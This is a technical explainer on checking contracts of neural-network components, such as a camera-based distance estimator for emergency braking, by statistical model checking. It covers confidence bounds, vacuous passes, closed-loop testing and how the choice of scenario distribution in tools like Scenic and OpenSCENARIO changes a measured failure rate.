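# Statistical model checking of contracts for learned components

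## Learned components, contracts and checking by simulation

Statistical model checking is a method for estimating how likely a system is to satisfy a formal requirement. An engineer simulates the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, checks each run against the requirement, and infers from the results how often the requirement holds. Computer scientists devised the method in the early 2000s for probabilistic models that were too large or too irregular for exact calculation. Engineers now also use it on systems that contain neural networks, such as cars that brake or steer by camera.

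A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might have a camera that takes twenty pictures a second, a neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from each picture, and a short piece of ordinary code that applies the brakes when that distance is too small for the current speed. The network is the learned component because its developers trained it on pictures labelled with the true distance, rather than writing a rule for turning pixels into metres. These parts and the road form a closed loop in which the estimate determines the braking, the braking changes the car's position, and the new position changes the next picture.

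### Why a proof is usually out of reach

Ideally, we would prove that the braking system works in every situation. Tools that attempt this for systems with neural networks start from a set of initial states. At each time step, they use the network and the equations of motion to compute an enclosure, which is a set containing every state the system could reach. If the enclosure never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. However, each enclosure is a little too large, and the excess accumulates. Verification is NP-complete even for a network in isolation, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

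*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the problems that such tools handle today. It reports on an annual friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. In the benchmark closest to emergency braking, a cruise controller must keep its distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The network has five layers of 20 neurons, and its inputs are exact numbers such as the gap and the two cars' relative speed. The tool CORA proved this case in about three seconds. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark with two layers of 256 neurons, CORA reached no verdict because its enclosure grew too fast, although the simulated trajectories looked stable.

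Verification is much harder when the system uses a camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires every component in the loop to be analysable, and there is no formula for what a camera will record on a given road. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a small generative network that produces an image for each state of the car. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car braking before a stationary obstacle. The state had two dimensions, distance and speed, and the images were 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and reached a verdict on all of them in greyscale, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. In colour, they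 had reached a verdict on just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours and expected the full run to take about 3,600.

The field is moving quickly, but verification still limits the choice of network. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a simpler one. The original estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but in ten hours of computing they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network. Their guarantees are also limited to the surrogate, which no theorem connects to a real camera.

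Another reason to want something other than a proof is that an engineer deciding whether to ship a network needs to know how often it fails. A network that misjudges a few odd pictures will fail any requirement of the form "always". In the greyscale case, 3,464 of the 10,000 cells contained at least one start from which the car failed, but this count doesn't show how often such starts occur in traffic or how much of each cell is bad.

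### What a contract is

A contract defines what counts as a failure. It consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component must meet when the assumption holds. For the distance estimator, the assumption might be that it is daytime, the road is dry and a vehicle is between 5 and 60 metres ahead. The guarantee might be that the estimate stays within 2 metres of the true distance at every time step.

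The contract applies to a run, which is one complete simulation and the record of states it produces (much of the literature calls this a "trace"). *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with learned components, writes a contract as C = (A, G). The assumption A and the guarantee G are formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or at the next step. A run satisfies C exactly when it satisfies A ⇒ G, so a run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract whatever the component does. For example, if the contract assumes no snow and snow falls during a simulation, the estimator may be wrong by 40 metres and still pass.

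Contracts on a car's parts have two advantages over testing the whole car against the requirement "never hit anything". First, engineers can check different parts in different ways. In their own braking example, Vin and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove the contract of the code that issues the braking command, and tested the perception system only where its radar and laser sensors came without a manufacturer's guarantee. Second, when developers retrain the network, they need to repeat the tests of the network's contract, but the proof about the braking code still holds.

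### Runs as tosses of a coin

To check a contract by statistical model checking, the engineer first fixes a probability distribution over situations (speeds, distances, lighting, the behaviour of the car in front). A computer draws n situations independently from this distribution, simulates each one and checks whether the resulting run satisfies the contract. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. The Xᵢ are independent, and each equals 1 with the same unknown probability p. This is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run drawn from the chosen distribution satisfies the contract. If k runs satisfy it, the natural estimate of p is k/n.

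The network may be deterministic, always giving the same estimate for the same picture. This is not a problem, because the randomness comes from sampling the situation.

Statistical model checking requires only that the system can be executed and that a finite run settles whether the property holds, as Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in *Statistical Model Checking*. The number of possible states and the inner structure of the network do not matter. Runs are independent, so a hundred machines can share them. However, the answer is only ever probable, and high accuracy takes a great many runs. Legay and Delahaye add that everything uncertain must have a probability, which matters a good deal for driving. A proof can cover the case where the car in front may or may not brake and we have no idea how often, but a simulation has to draw one or the other, so somebody must specify the probability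 of braking.

From the verdicts an engineer can try to learn two different things about p.

Estimation produces an interval for p, or just a lower bound, such as "p is at least 0.97". Hypothesis testing only decides whether p reaches a required value θ, set beforehand. A test can make two kinds of error, rejecting a component that meets the requirement or accepting one that does not, and the engineer chooses a maximum probability for each. A lower bound above θ also settles the test, but a test can often stop sooner than estimation. If θ is 0.9 and the component fails half of its first forty runs, the test can reject it without determining whether p is 0.45 or 0.55. When p is very close to θ, telling the two apart takes a very large number of runs, so practical tests allow either result within a narrow band around θ.

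### Two numbers in every result

Suppose the distance estimator passes all of 300 runs. If its probability of satisfying the contract were 99% or less, it would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The engineer can therefore report with 95% confidence that the estimator satisfies its contract with probability at least 99%. If she had chosen a confidence level of 99% beforehand, the same runs would have supported a bound of only 98.4%.

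The estimator is the same in both reports. The bounds of 99% and 98.4% are on the satisfaction probability, which is how often the component meets its contract. The confidence levels of 95% and 99% describe how often the procedure would produce a correct bound over repeated use. Raising the confidence level weakens the bound that a given set of runs can support, but does not make the car any safer. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages, usually close to 100. Vin and colleagues keep them separate in an imagined regulation that requires a car to keep a minimum distance "in at least y% of cases with z confidence".

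A stated confidence level can be wrong. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available tools and found that many give wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence levels allow, often because they use textbook approximations that are inaccurate for some values of the true probability p. They call a method sound if it is right at least as often as its confidence level, whatever the value of p. This matters for safety work because a good component has a p close to 1, one of the values for which the approximations are poor.

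### Where the method came from

Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical model checking*, date the field from 2002, when Younes and Simmons proposed verifying probabilistic systems by hypothesis testing in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Their method was meant for systems whose timing was too complicated for any existing symbolic method, and it required only a way to generate sample paths. They described their verification as "probabilistic in two senses" because the property contains a probability and confidence in the verdict is also probabilistic. They adapted their test from a procedure by the statistician Abraham Wald that determines after each run whether another is needed.

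The estimation form followed in 2004, when Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues published *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*. Their method estimates p to within a chosen error and with a chosen confidence, using a number of runs known in advance. Their best-known trial was a protocol for the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n processes share n forks and each needs two of them to eat. With three philosophers, the exact tool PRISM took 0.4 seconds and sampling took 35 seconds. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and sampling was faster, at 531 seconds against PRISM's 2,470. PRISM ran out of memory with 30 philosophers, while the sampling tool still worked with 100.

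In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) studied systems already in service, which the analyst can observe but not control. The analyst has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot generate more, so it makes no sense to choose error rates in advance. Their algorithm instead computed how strongly the existing runs supported a verdict, and could also return "don't know". According to Legay and Delahaye, Younes later showed that this first solution was incorrect. In *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, Younes recommends the 2002 approach wherever one can simulate on demand, because it gives full control over the probability of error.

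The meaning of "black box" has since changed, which can mislead readers of the older papers. Engineers now call a neural network a black box because its workings are opaque. But they can run the network in a simulator as often as they like, and in that respect the distance estimator resembles the systems of Younes and Simmons. A folder of recordings from cars on the road would be a black box in the sense of Sen and colleagues.

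### From known models to networks in simulators

In the dining-philosophers trial, the model specified the probability of every step, so p was a fixed number and an exact tool could in principle check the sampled answer. For a neural network in a simulator, p depends on the network, the distribution of situations, and the simulator that turns each situation into a run. The distribution and the simulator are now separate assumptions.

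In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues show how much the distribution matters. They tested one neural driving controller on several routes, with 1,000 simulated runs on each, against the requirement that the car never stay below a set low speed for more than three consecutive steps. On a route made up of a curve, an intersection, a straight, another intersection and another curve, 38% of the runs passed. On a straight followed by one randomly chosen piece of road (a curve, an intersection or a roundabout), 98% passed. Because the controller had not been trained to meet this requirement, the gap between the routes is more notable than the low figure.

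Part of it is length, because a longer route gives the controller more chances to slow down. But road layout cannot explain the 98%. The controller passed only 67.5% of its runs on a straight followed by an intersection alone. If the random choice was even, that route made up a third of those drives, which would keep the total below 90%. Something else in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the starting speeds or the exact shape of the roads. A satisfaction probability is therefore close to meaningless without its full distribution, and Pomalapally and colleagues note that engineers must typically repeat the check whenever the scenario changes.

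A less obvious assumption is that the simulator matches reality. Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their testing procedure is sound for the simulated system, and they leave the difference from reality to future work. In their braking study, they modelled the camera as the true distance plus a little random noise. This was reasonable for showing how their tool combines evidence, but real networks tend to err systematically, on particular vehicles or in particular light. More runs of the same simulation would never reveal those errors.

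These dependencies set the order of the work. The engineer first writes the contract precisely enough for a program to decide whether each run satisfies it, and then settles the distribution of test situations, because p is undefined until both exist. The engineer can then choose a statistical method and a number of runs, with special techniques if failures are very rare. Measuring the margin by which each run passes, and mapping how p varies with weather, light or speed, adds detail missing from a single probability. The next step is to gather evidence that the simulator resembles the road. After each retraining of the network, the engineer must decide again which tests still count. The estimate can then serve as a premise in a proof about the whole braking system, or as part of a submission to a regulator.

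## Writing a contract that each run can pass or fail

A contract for statistical model checking needs numbers and a time limit, so that a program can decide whether each run satisfies it. Suppose the engineer requires that, in every frame of a 10-second run, the distance estimator's output is within 2 metres of the true distance whenever the vehicle ahead is 5 to 60 metres away and visibility exceeds 100 metres. She wants to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs satisfy this contract.

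The example is invented, and 99% is a lenient figure. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second stretches. If violations occurred independently, an estimator with a 99% chance of satisfying the contract in each stretch would have less than a 3% chance of completing the hour without a violation.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Let d be the true distance in metres, e the network's estimate and v the visibility. In bounded temporal logic, where every temporal operator carries a time limit, the contract is:

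□[0,10] ((5 ≤ d ≤ 60 and v > 100) ⇒ |e − d| ≤ 2)

The box means "at every frame from 0 to 10 seconds". A monitor is a program that reads the record of a run and checks whether such a formula holds. At 20 frames a second, it has 200 frames to check. The run fails if, in any frame, the distance and visibility are in range but the estimate is off by more than 2 metres. Otherwise it passes. Some monitors also compute a robustness value, the margin by which the run passed or failed. The monitor needs the true distance, which is available in a simulator but rarely in traffic.

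Even "distance" needs a definition. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, first wrote their contracts for an abstract model in which every car was a point. In the driving simulator CARLA, cars are boxes, and a car changing lanes can have its centre in the next lane while one corner is already in the way, so they measured the distance to the nearest corner in the lane.

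The formula applies the implication frame by frame. If the assumption and the guarantee each covered the whole run instead, a run could pass because of an error that the test should catch. Suppose the estimate is 10 metres too long, so the car brakes late and ends up 4 metres from the vehicle ahead. The assumption then no longer holds throughout the run, so the run passes.

A contract needs a time limit so that every run can either pass or fail. Without one, a single bad frame shows that "always" is false, but no finite run can show that it is true, since the next frame might be bad. A finite run also can't show that "eventually" is false, because the event might still happen after the simulation stops. An early extension of the method handles the unbounded operator "until", but Legay and Delahaye describe it as extremely slow.

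Time limits also determine how long to simulate. A more forgiving contract might require the estimate to recover within half a second whenever it is off by more than 2 metres. Checking this contract over 10 seconds requires 10.5 seconds of simulation, because an estimate that is off in the last frame still has half a second to recover.

### Why the run is the trial

Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the 200 frames in a run do not count as 200 independent tests. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked frame by frame whether vehicle detectors met a performance requirement on recorded drives. In clear conditions, the verdict changed between consecutive frames in only 268 of 2,415 pairs, or 11%. This may be partly because one verdict was much more common than the other, but that is a less likely explanation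 for another of their results. They predicted a detector's verdicts on unseen frames, under many simulated weather conditions, by copying the results from the most similar frame of the same drive. When they held out random frames, 24% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 39% when they held out a continuous stretch, which removed the near-duplicates.

Counting frames as independent trials can make a tiny test look conclusive. If no trial fails, 459 independent trials are enough to show with 99% confidence that the probability of passing is at least 99%, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Three runs contain 600 frames, so they would appear to be enough, even though they cover only half a minute behind the same van in the same light. When each run counts as one trial, three passes support a lower bound of only about 21.5% at the same confidence, because 0.215³ ≈ 0.01.

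The same frame-level error rate can produce very different run failure rates. Suppose 1% of frames are bad, an average of two per run, and a single bad frame fails a run. If the bad frames fill whole runs, perhaps because the network misjudges one type of truck from start to finish, 1% of runs fail. If every run contains exactly two bad frames, all runs fail. If the bad frames are scattered independently, about 87% of runs fail.

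The order of the errors can matter too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It assumes that the tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections and that five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen scattered misses would be far less dangerous than fourteen in a row, but the number of missed frames is the same in both cases. A contract on the whole run can distinguish them, for example by requiring that the estimate is never wrong for nine frames in a row.

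If a monitor gives one verdict per run, the verdicts are independent as long as the engineer draws the situations independently, however strongly the 200 frames within a run depend on each other. The engineer could instead bound the probability of failure at each frame and add up the bounds. To keep the total below 1% over 200 frames, each frame could then fail in at most 0.005% of runs, which is much harder to show. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, note that bounds of this kind become too conservative to be practical as runs get longer. Their paper and *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) both treat a whole trajectory as one sample, so errors within it may be correlated.

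### Passes that test nothing

Logicians call a pass vacuous when a run satisfies a contract only because the assumption never held. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule about engine speed that applies only if a car exceeds a speed of 100 within 40 seconds. A slower car satisfies the rule without testing it. A second monitor can detect this by checking whether the condition was false throughout the period in which it could have mattered. For the distance estimator, the monitor checks whether the assumption failed in all 200 frames. Recording how many frames it held in is also useful, because a run with only three relevant frames tests the contract very little.

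Vacuous passes can hide a poor component. Suppose the assumption holds at some point in only 40% of runs, and 1% of all runs violate the contract. The estimator appears to meet its 99% requirement, but every violation falls within that 40%, so it fails in 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%, of the runs where the contract applies. If the assumption held in only 1% of runs, a network that failed in all of them would still reach 99%.

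The engineer can therefore estimate the probability that the implication holds, which is 99% here, or the conditional probability that the guarantee holds given that the contract applies, which is 97.5%. She needs the implication for a proof about the whole braking system, which shows that the car is safe in every run where all the components satisfy their contracts. The probability of an unsafe run is then at most the sum of the contracts' failure probabilities, each measured over all runs. Foggy runs can count as passes for the estimator because another part of the argument, perhaps a rule that slows the car down, has to deal with fog.

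She needs the conditional probability to judge the network itself, to compare it with another, and to predict what happens when the mix of situations changes. If the car moves to a region where the contract applies in 80% of runs and the conditional failure rate stays at 2.5%, then 2% of all runs violate the contract, and the same network now misses the requirement.

To estimate the conditional probability, the engineer discards the vacuous runs. If 40% of runs are useful, obtaining 459 useful runs takes about 1,150 simulations. Alternatively, the engineer can sample only situations in which the assumption holds in the first frame. Then no run is vacuous, and the two probabilities are equal.

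### Testing the estimator alone or in the loop

The easiest test to run gives the network a fixed set of pictures and compares its estimates with the true distances. The network's errors don't affect which pictures it receives next. If each picture comes from a separately drawn situation, each one can count as a valid trial, but the result is an error rate per picture rather than per run.

In the closed loop, an overestimate delays braking, so the next images show the vehicle ahead from closer than they would have after a correct estimate. Errors can therefore lead the car into situations where the network performs worse. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues saw this in a simulated lane-keeping vehicle (*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, 2023). When the vehicle was at the edge of the road and pointed away from the centre of the lane, its network often failed, and the controller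 steered it off the road.

This feedback matters because a probability depends on how often the car reaches each state, which the network and the braking code determine together. It would not matter if the guarantee held in every possible state. Geng and colleagues give the example of camera images that blur at high speed. Braking code that slows the car early could hide a network's weakness on blurred images, and a later version that brakes harder and later could expose it. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) explicitly requires, for its own error bounds, that the recorded runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process. Tests on fixed pictures are a good way to reject weak networks with little effort, but the 99% requirement applies to runs of the complete loop.

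### Deriving the contract from the loop

Ideally, we derive the 2-metre tolerance from how much error the braking code can absorb. Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, so it travels 1 metre between frames. The code brakes once the estimated distance falls below the stopping distance plus a 3-metre margin, so an underestimate only makes the car brake early. A 2-metre overestimate delays braking by up to 2 metres, and the wait for the next frame adds up to 1 metre. The margin covers both, if we ignore any delay in the brakes. At 10 metres per second, the car travels only half a metre between frames, so the same margin could absorb a 2.5-metre overestimate.

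Astorga and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method and introduced the term "perception contract". They start with a controller that is provably safe when it receives the exact state of the system. The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. Some wrong estimates still lead the controller to an action that keeps the system inside the invariant. A perception contract is a set of pairs of true states and estimates that contains only such harmless errors. A solver can check that the errors are harmless, but the network has to be tested to see whether its estimates satisfy the contract.

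The tolerated error depends on the state. A vehicle in the middle of its lane can cope with a larger error than one at the edge. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, so they had a program learn them from 24,144 simulated images. The program proposed a contract, a solver looked for a harmful error that the contract allowed, and the program used any such error to improve its next proposal.

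They also had to relax the original invariant, which required the vehicle to move closer to the centre line at every step, because near the line even a tiny error can put the vehicle on the wrong side. They tested the learned contracts on 800 closed-loop runs of 20 seconds. With the relaxed invariant, in regions where all the training images had been safe, the contracts correctly classified 99.89% of the network's estimates as harmless or harmful. This figure is per frame, and each run has 400 frames, so mistakes in 0.11% of frames could affect anywhere from hardly any runs to 44% of them, depending on how the mistakes cluster.

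*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a perception contract as a set of allowed estimates for each state, with two requirements. Conformance means that the network's estimate always lies in the allowed set. Correctness means that the system stays inside the invariant whichever allowed estimate the controller receives. Engineers can prove correctness from a model of the car and its controller, but they can check conformance only on data. Statistical model checking is a way to check conformance with a stated probability and confidence.

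Miao and colleagues tested a camera-based cruise control in CARLA in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With exact state information, all 54 ended safely. With learned perception, only the nine in clear weather did. They then trained a second network to predict which true states could lie behind each estimate, and had the controller act on the riskiest of them. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, so conformance had failed and the safety theorem did not apply. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

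### Checking contracts on simulated traffic

Goyal and colleagues combined a proof about contracts with test runs of InterFuser, an existing AI driving agent, on a simulated highway. They wrote separate contracts for the environment, perception and control. The perception contract allowed a position error of up to 2 metres at every instant. They used a model checker to prove that the contracts together rule out a collision with a vehicle in front, and to generate 144 traffic situations. They simulated each situation in two kinds of weather and used monitors to check every contract on the resulting 288 runs.

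The agent crashed in 62 runs. The perception contract failed in 169, partly because a single bad instant was enough to fail a run, and each run lasted at least 30 seconds. To find the causes of the crashes, Goyal and colleagues looked only at the last continuous stretch of danger before each impact. The perception contract failed during that stretch in 58 of the 62 crashes, and the control contract in 52.

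In three crashes, all the contracts for the driving agent held. Given the proof, this suggested a mistake in the set-up. The mistake was in the definition of a crash. Another vehicle had hit the car while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the monitor counted this as a frontal collision.

The 169 failures in 288 runs do not give an estimate of the satisfaction probability, because the model checker selected situations to cover different arrangements of vehicles around the car, regardless of how often each occurs in traffic.

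## Choosing the distribution of test scenarios

A failure rate is an average over situations, so it depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the distance estimator violates its contract in 0.2% of runs by day and 4% at night. If 10% of the test runs are at night, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%, and the estimator meets its 1% limit. If a delivery company uses the same estimator and does 30% of its driving at night, the failure rate is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.34%, which is over the limit.

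The network is the same in both cases, and each figure is correct for its own distribution. More tests with 10% night driving would only estimate the 0.58% figure more precisely.

### Reweighting old runs

If the engineer recorded whether each run was by day or at night, she can estimate the company's failure rate without new simulations. She gives each night run a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each day run a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, then averages the weighted results. In general, a run's weight is the probability of its situation in deployment divided by its probability in the test. (A similar calculation helps with estimating rare failures.)

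Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Only about 100 of the 1,000 old runs were at night, and about four of those failed. The new estimate depends mostly on those four failures, and its variance is nearly three times that of an estimate from 1,000 new runs with 30% at night.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same. If all the night tests were on lit city streets, the 4% failure rate may not hold on country roads. Reweighting also can't account for snow if the test included no snowy runs.

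### A program that defines a distribution

Real test distributions involve many more variables than day and night, so engineers write them in a scenario description language. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a language of the same name in which a short program defines a probability distribution over traffic scenes. After a line that loads the map, a program for the braking example might read:

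```
param light = Discrete({'day': 7, 'night': 3})
ego = new Car on road
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 60),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to intersection) > 80
```

The first line makes it night in 30% of scenes and passes the result to the simulator. The second puts the tested car, `ego`, at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The third puts another car straight ahead at a random distance between 5 and 60 metres, and the fourth turns that car by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road. The last line is a hard requirement that keeps only scenes more than 80 metres from an intersection.

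Scenic enforces requirements by rejection sampling. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the tool draws a value for every random quantity, checks the requirements, and discards the scene and draws again if any of them fails. The accepted scenes follow the original distribution conditioned on the requirements. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the accepted values of x are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

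That example is harmless, but a requirement can also change variables that it doesn't mention. Suppose the engineer wants realistic traffic and requires at least three vehicles in view. If 95% of day scenes and 50% of night scenes meet this requirement, the share of night scenes falls from 30% to about 18%, even though the first line of the program still has weights of 7 and 3. The failure rates within day scenes and within night scenes don't change, but the overall rate falls from 1.34% to 0.90%, and the estimator passes.

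By default, Scenic also requires that objects do not overlap, are visible from `ego` and lie inside the permitted area, which for cars is the road. On a bend, a point 60 metres straight ahead is often off the road. Suppose half of the road network consists of bends on which only gaps under 20 metres fit. Scenic then rejects 73% of the scenes on bends, so bends make up about 21% of the test scenes instead of half. A CARLA tutorial instead uses `following roadDirection`, which measures the gap along the road and largely avoids this problem.

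These effects can be large. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws per accepted scene. At several hundred draws, the tool discards more than 99% of the scenes that the other lines of the program generate. An engineer can check the distribution of the accepted scenes by generating a few thousand of them, without simulating them, and counting how many are at night, on bends and so on.

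The soft requirement `require[0.3] night` enforces the condition in 30% of scenes and ignores it in the rest. If 10% of scenes would be at night anyway, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of scenes will be at night, rather than 30%.

Requirements on a whole simulation are more dangerous, because the network's own errors can break them. With `require always`, Scenic checks a condition at every time step and discards the simulation if the condition ever fails. Suppose the engineer requires the cars to stay at least 3 metres apart, and 134 of 10,000 runs violate the contract. If the cars come closer than 3 metres in 80 of those 134 runs, Scenic discards the 80, and the failure rate appears to be 54/9,920, or 0.54%, instead of 1.34%. Conditions that depend on the tested car's behaviour therefore belong in the contract's monitor.

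### Sets of situations without probabilities

The car industry's standard language for scenarios is OpenSCENARIO DSL, published by the standards body ASAM (2026). It is now at version 2.2, and its contributors include BMW, Bosch and Volvo. A line in this language might allow a car to start anywhere between 25 and 60 metres along a road. Unlike a similar-looking range in Scenic, this range doesn't make every distance equally likely.

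ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* instead describes a scenario by its "legal space", the set of situations that fit the description. A tool may pick values from a range in fixed steps, according to a distribution function, or at random. According to ASAM's *Semantics*, any way of executing a scenario is valid if it produces runs that fit the description. Two tools could therefore follow the standard, read the same file and measure failure rates of 0.58% and 1.34%.

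Engineers can add probabilities themselves. ASAM's *Parameter distributions* shows how to choose a car, truck or motorcycle with weights of 30, 30 and 40, but users must supply external functions for normal, uniform and Poisson distributions. Version 2.2 still covers the subject only in a non-binding annex (ASAM, 2026). ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, part of the sister standard OpenSCENARIO XML, itself defines normal, log-normal and uniform distributions and sets of weighted values, and lets users fix the random seed and the number of runs.

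A Scenic program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenarios, while an OpenSCENARIO DSL file defines only a set of them. To use the file for statistical model checking, the engineer has to add a distribution over that set and a tool that draws independent samples from it.

### Where the probabilities come from

In one model of traffic, Fremont and colleagues took the colours of cars from real-world statistics but chose uniformly among the 13 car models available in their simulator, the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only the colour distribution supports a statement about real traffic, although the code for both distributions looks alike.

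Records of driving or flights are the best basis for a claim about how often a component will fail in service, as long as conditions in service resemble those in the records. They work well for light, weather and types of vehicle, which the tested car can't influence, but less well for the gap to the car in front, because a human driver produced the recorded gaps and the automated car may keep different ones. It is safer to take only the starting conditions from the records and let the simulation produce the gaps. Records also contain few rare situations, and separate tables for rain, high speed and darkness don't show how often all three occur together.

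Expert judgement can replace missing records, for example before a launch in a new city. The estimate is only as good as the judgement, so it makes sense to ask the experts for a range. If they expect between 15% and 25% of driving to be at night, the failure rate lies between 0.77% and 1.15%. This range includes the estimator's 1% limit, so their judgement does not settle whether the estimator meets it.

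Uniform coverage gives every value in a range the same weight. It is useful for finding weak spots and for comparing two networks on the same situations, but it does not reflect how often each situation occurs. It also depends on the choice of variable. If speed is uniform between 10 and 30 metres per second, half of the runs are faster than 20 metres per second. If stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed and is uniform over the corresponding range instead, 62.5% of the runs are faster than 20 metres per second.

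### Other drivers' choices

It is harder to assign probabilities to other drivers' decisions than to the weather. *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) models a scenario as a Markov decision process, in which some steps are random and others are choices. The choices have no probabilities until someone supplies a policy, a rule for how each agent acts.

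Suppose the estimator fails in 0.3% of runs when the car ahead keeps going and in 5% when it brakes hard. Without a policy for the car ahead, the failure rate could be anything from 0.3% to 5%, so the satisfaction probability p is undefined. If the policy makes that car brake hard in 4% of runs, the failure rate is about 0.49%.

In Scenic, a policy is a piece of code called a behaviour. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes when a pedestrian comes too close. The code draws the driver's threshold distance once per run, between 4 and 7 metres, but draws a slightly different braking strength at every time step. The threshold represents a habit that varies between drivers, while the changes in braking strength represent small variations in how a driver presses the pedal. If the code drew a new threshold at every step, the driver would brake almost as soon as a pedestrian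 came within 7 metres.

Weights on events need the same attention. A Scenic program can choose among a driver who runs a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car with weights of 2, 1 and 1, but it chooses only among the events that are possible at a given location. On a road with no room to park, the probability of the red-light runner rises from a half to two thirds.

An engineer who doesn't want to guess the distribution can use the worst case, which is 5% in the braking example. The worst case is easy to find with two options, but drivers have many possible policies, and simulation tests only those somebody writes down. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, 2025) bounds the probability of error over every possible order of a set of scenarios, for cases where nobody knows the layout of the environment in advance. Its case studies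 are an aircraft that steers itself along taxiways and a small racing car. The method calculates probabilities from a model of the system instead of sampling, which takes more computation than simulation but gives a different kind of guarantee.

### Why a search for failures gives no estimate

Some tools are designed to search for failures. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that can run simulations from a Scenic program. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists three active samplers (cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation) and two passive ones. An active sampler uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next situation. The cross-entropy sampler, for example, gradually concentrates on situations with low scores. If the score is the margin by which a run satisfies the contract, low scores correspond to failures and near-failures.

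Averaging the results of such a search doesn't estimate p. Suppose the search starts with 10% of runs at night and chooses night more often as failures accumulate, until 60% of all its runs have been at night. With the same day and night failure rates as before, 2.48% of the runs fail. In practice the figure would be higher, because the search would also concentrate on the worst nights. The figure also depends on how good the search is and how long it runs. The runs aren't independent either, since the search chooses each scenario based on earlier results.

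A failure found by searching for counterexamples shows developers what to fix. But as Vin and colleagues point out, the search gives no probabilistic guarantee for a given model of the environment.

The passive Halton sampler, which ignores earlier results and spreads its points evenly over a range, is easier to overlook. According to Scenic's source code documentation, it is the default whenever a program leaves the sampling of a parameter to VerifAI. Changing `Range(5, 60)` to `VerifaiRange(5, 60)` therefore replaces independent random gaps with evenly spread ones. The average result is still a reasonable estimate, and often a more accurate one, but the confidence calculations for independent coin tosses no longer apply.

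### Assembling long drives from short ones

A new route usually requires new simulations, because the car's state when it enters each piece of road depends on the road before it. Researchers have tried to avoid these new simulations by simulating short pieces of road and combining the results.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues did this for two simulated cars, one following the other. The cars drove along a straight to an intersection, where the leader turned left, turned right or went straight on with equal probability. The follower had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind. They simulated the first straight, saved the states in which the cars reached the intersection, and started the three continuations from those states. To get the overall probability, they averaged the results for the continuations and multiplied the average by the result for the straight. With random sampling, simulating complete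 drives took 3.85 times as many simulator steps and gave a similar probability.

They also state a theorem that the combined result keeps the guarantee of the underlying statistical method. In the proof sketch, they argue that each part is correct up to its own statistical error, but those errors add up. If each of four parts has a bound with 95% confidence, we can be only 80% confident that all four bounds hold. They stopped their experiments once the standard error of the average end state had settled, which does not limit the error in the satisfaction probability.

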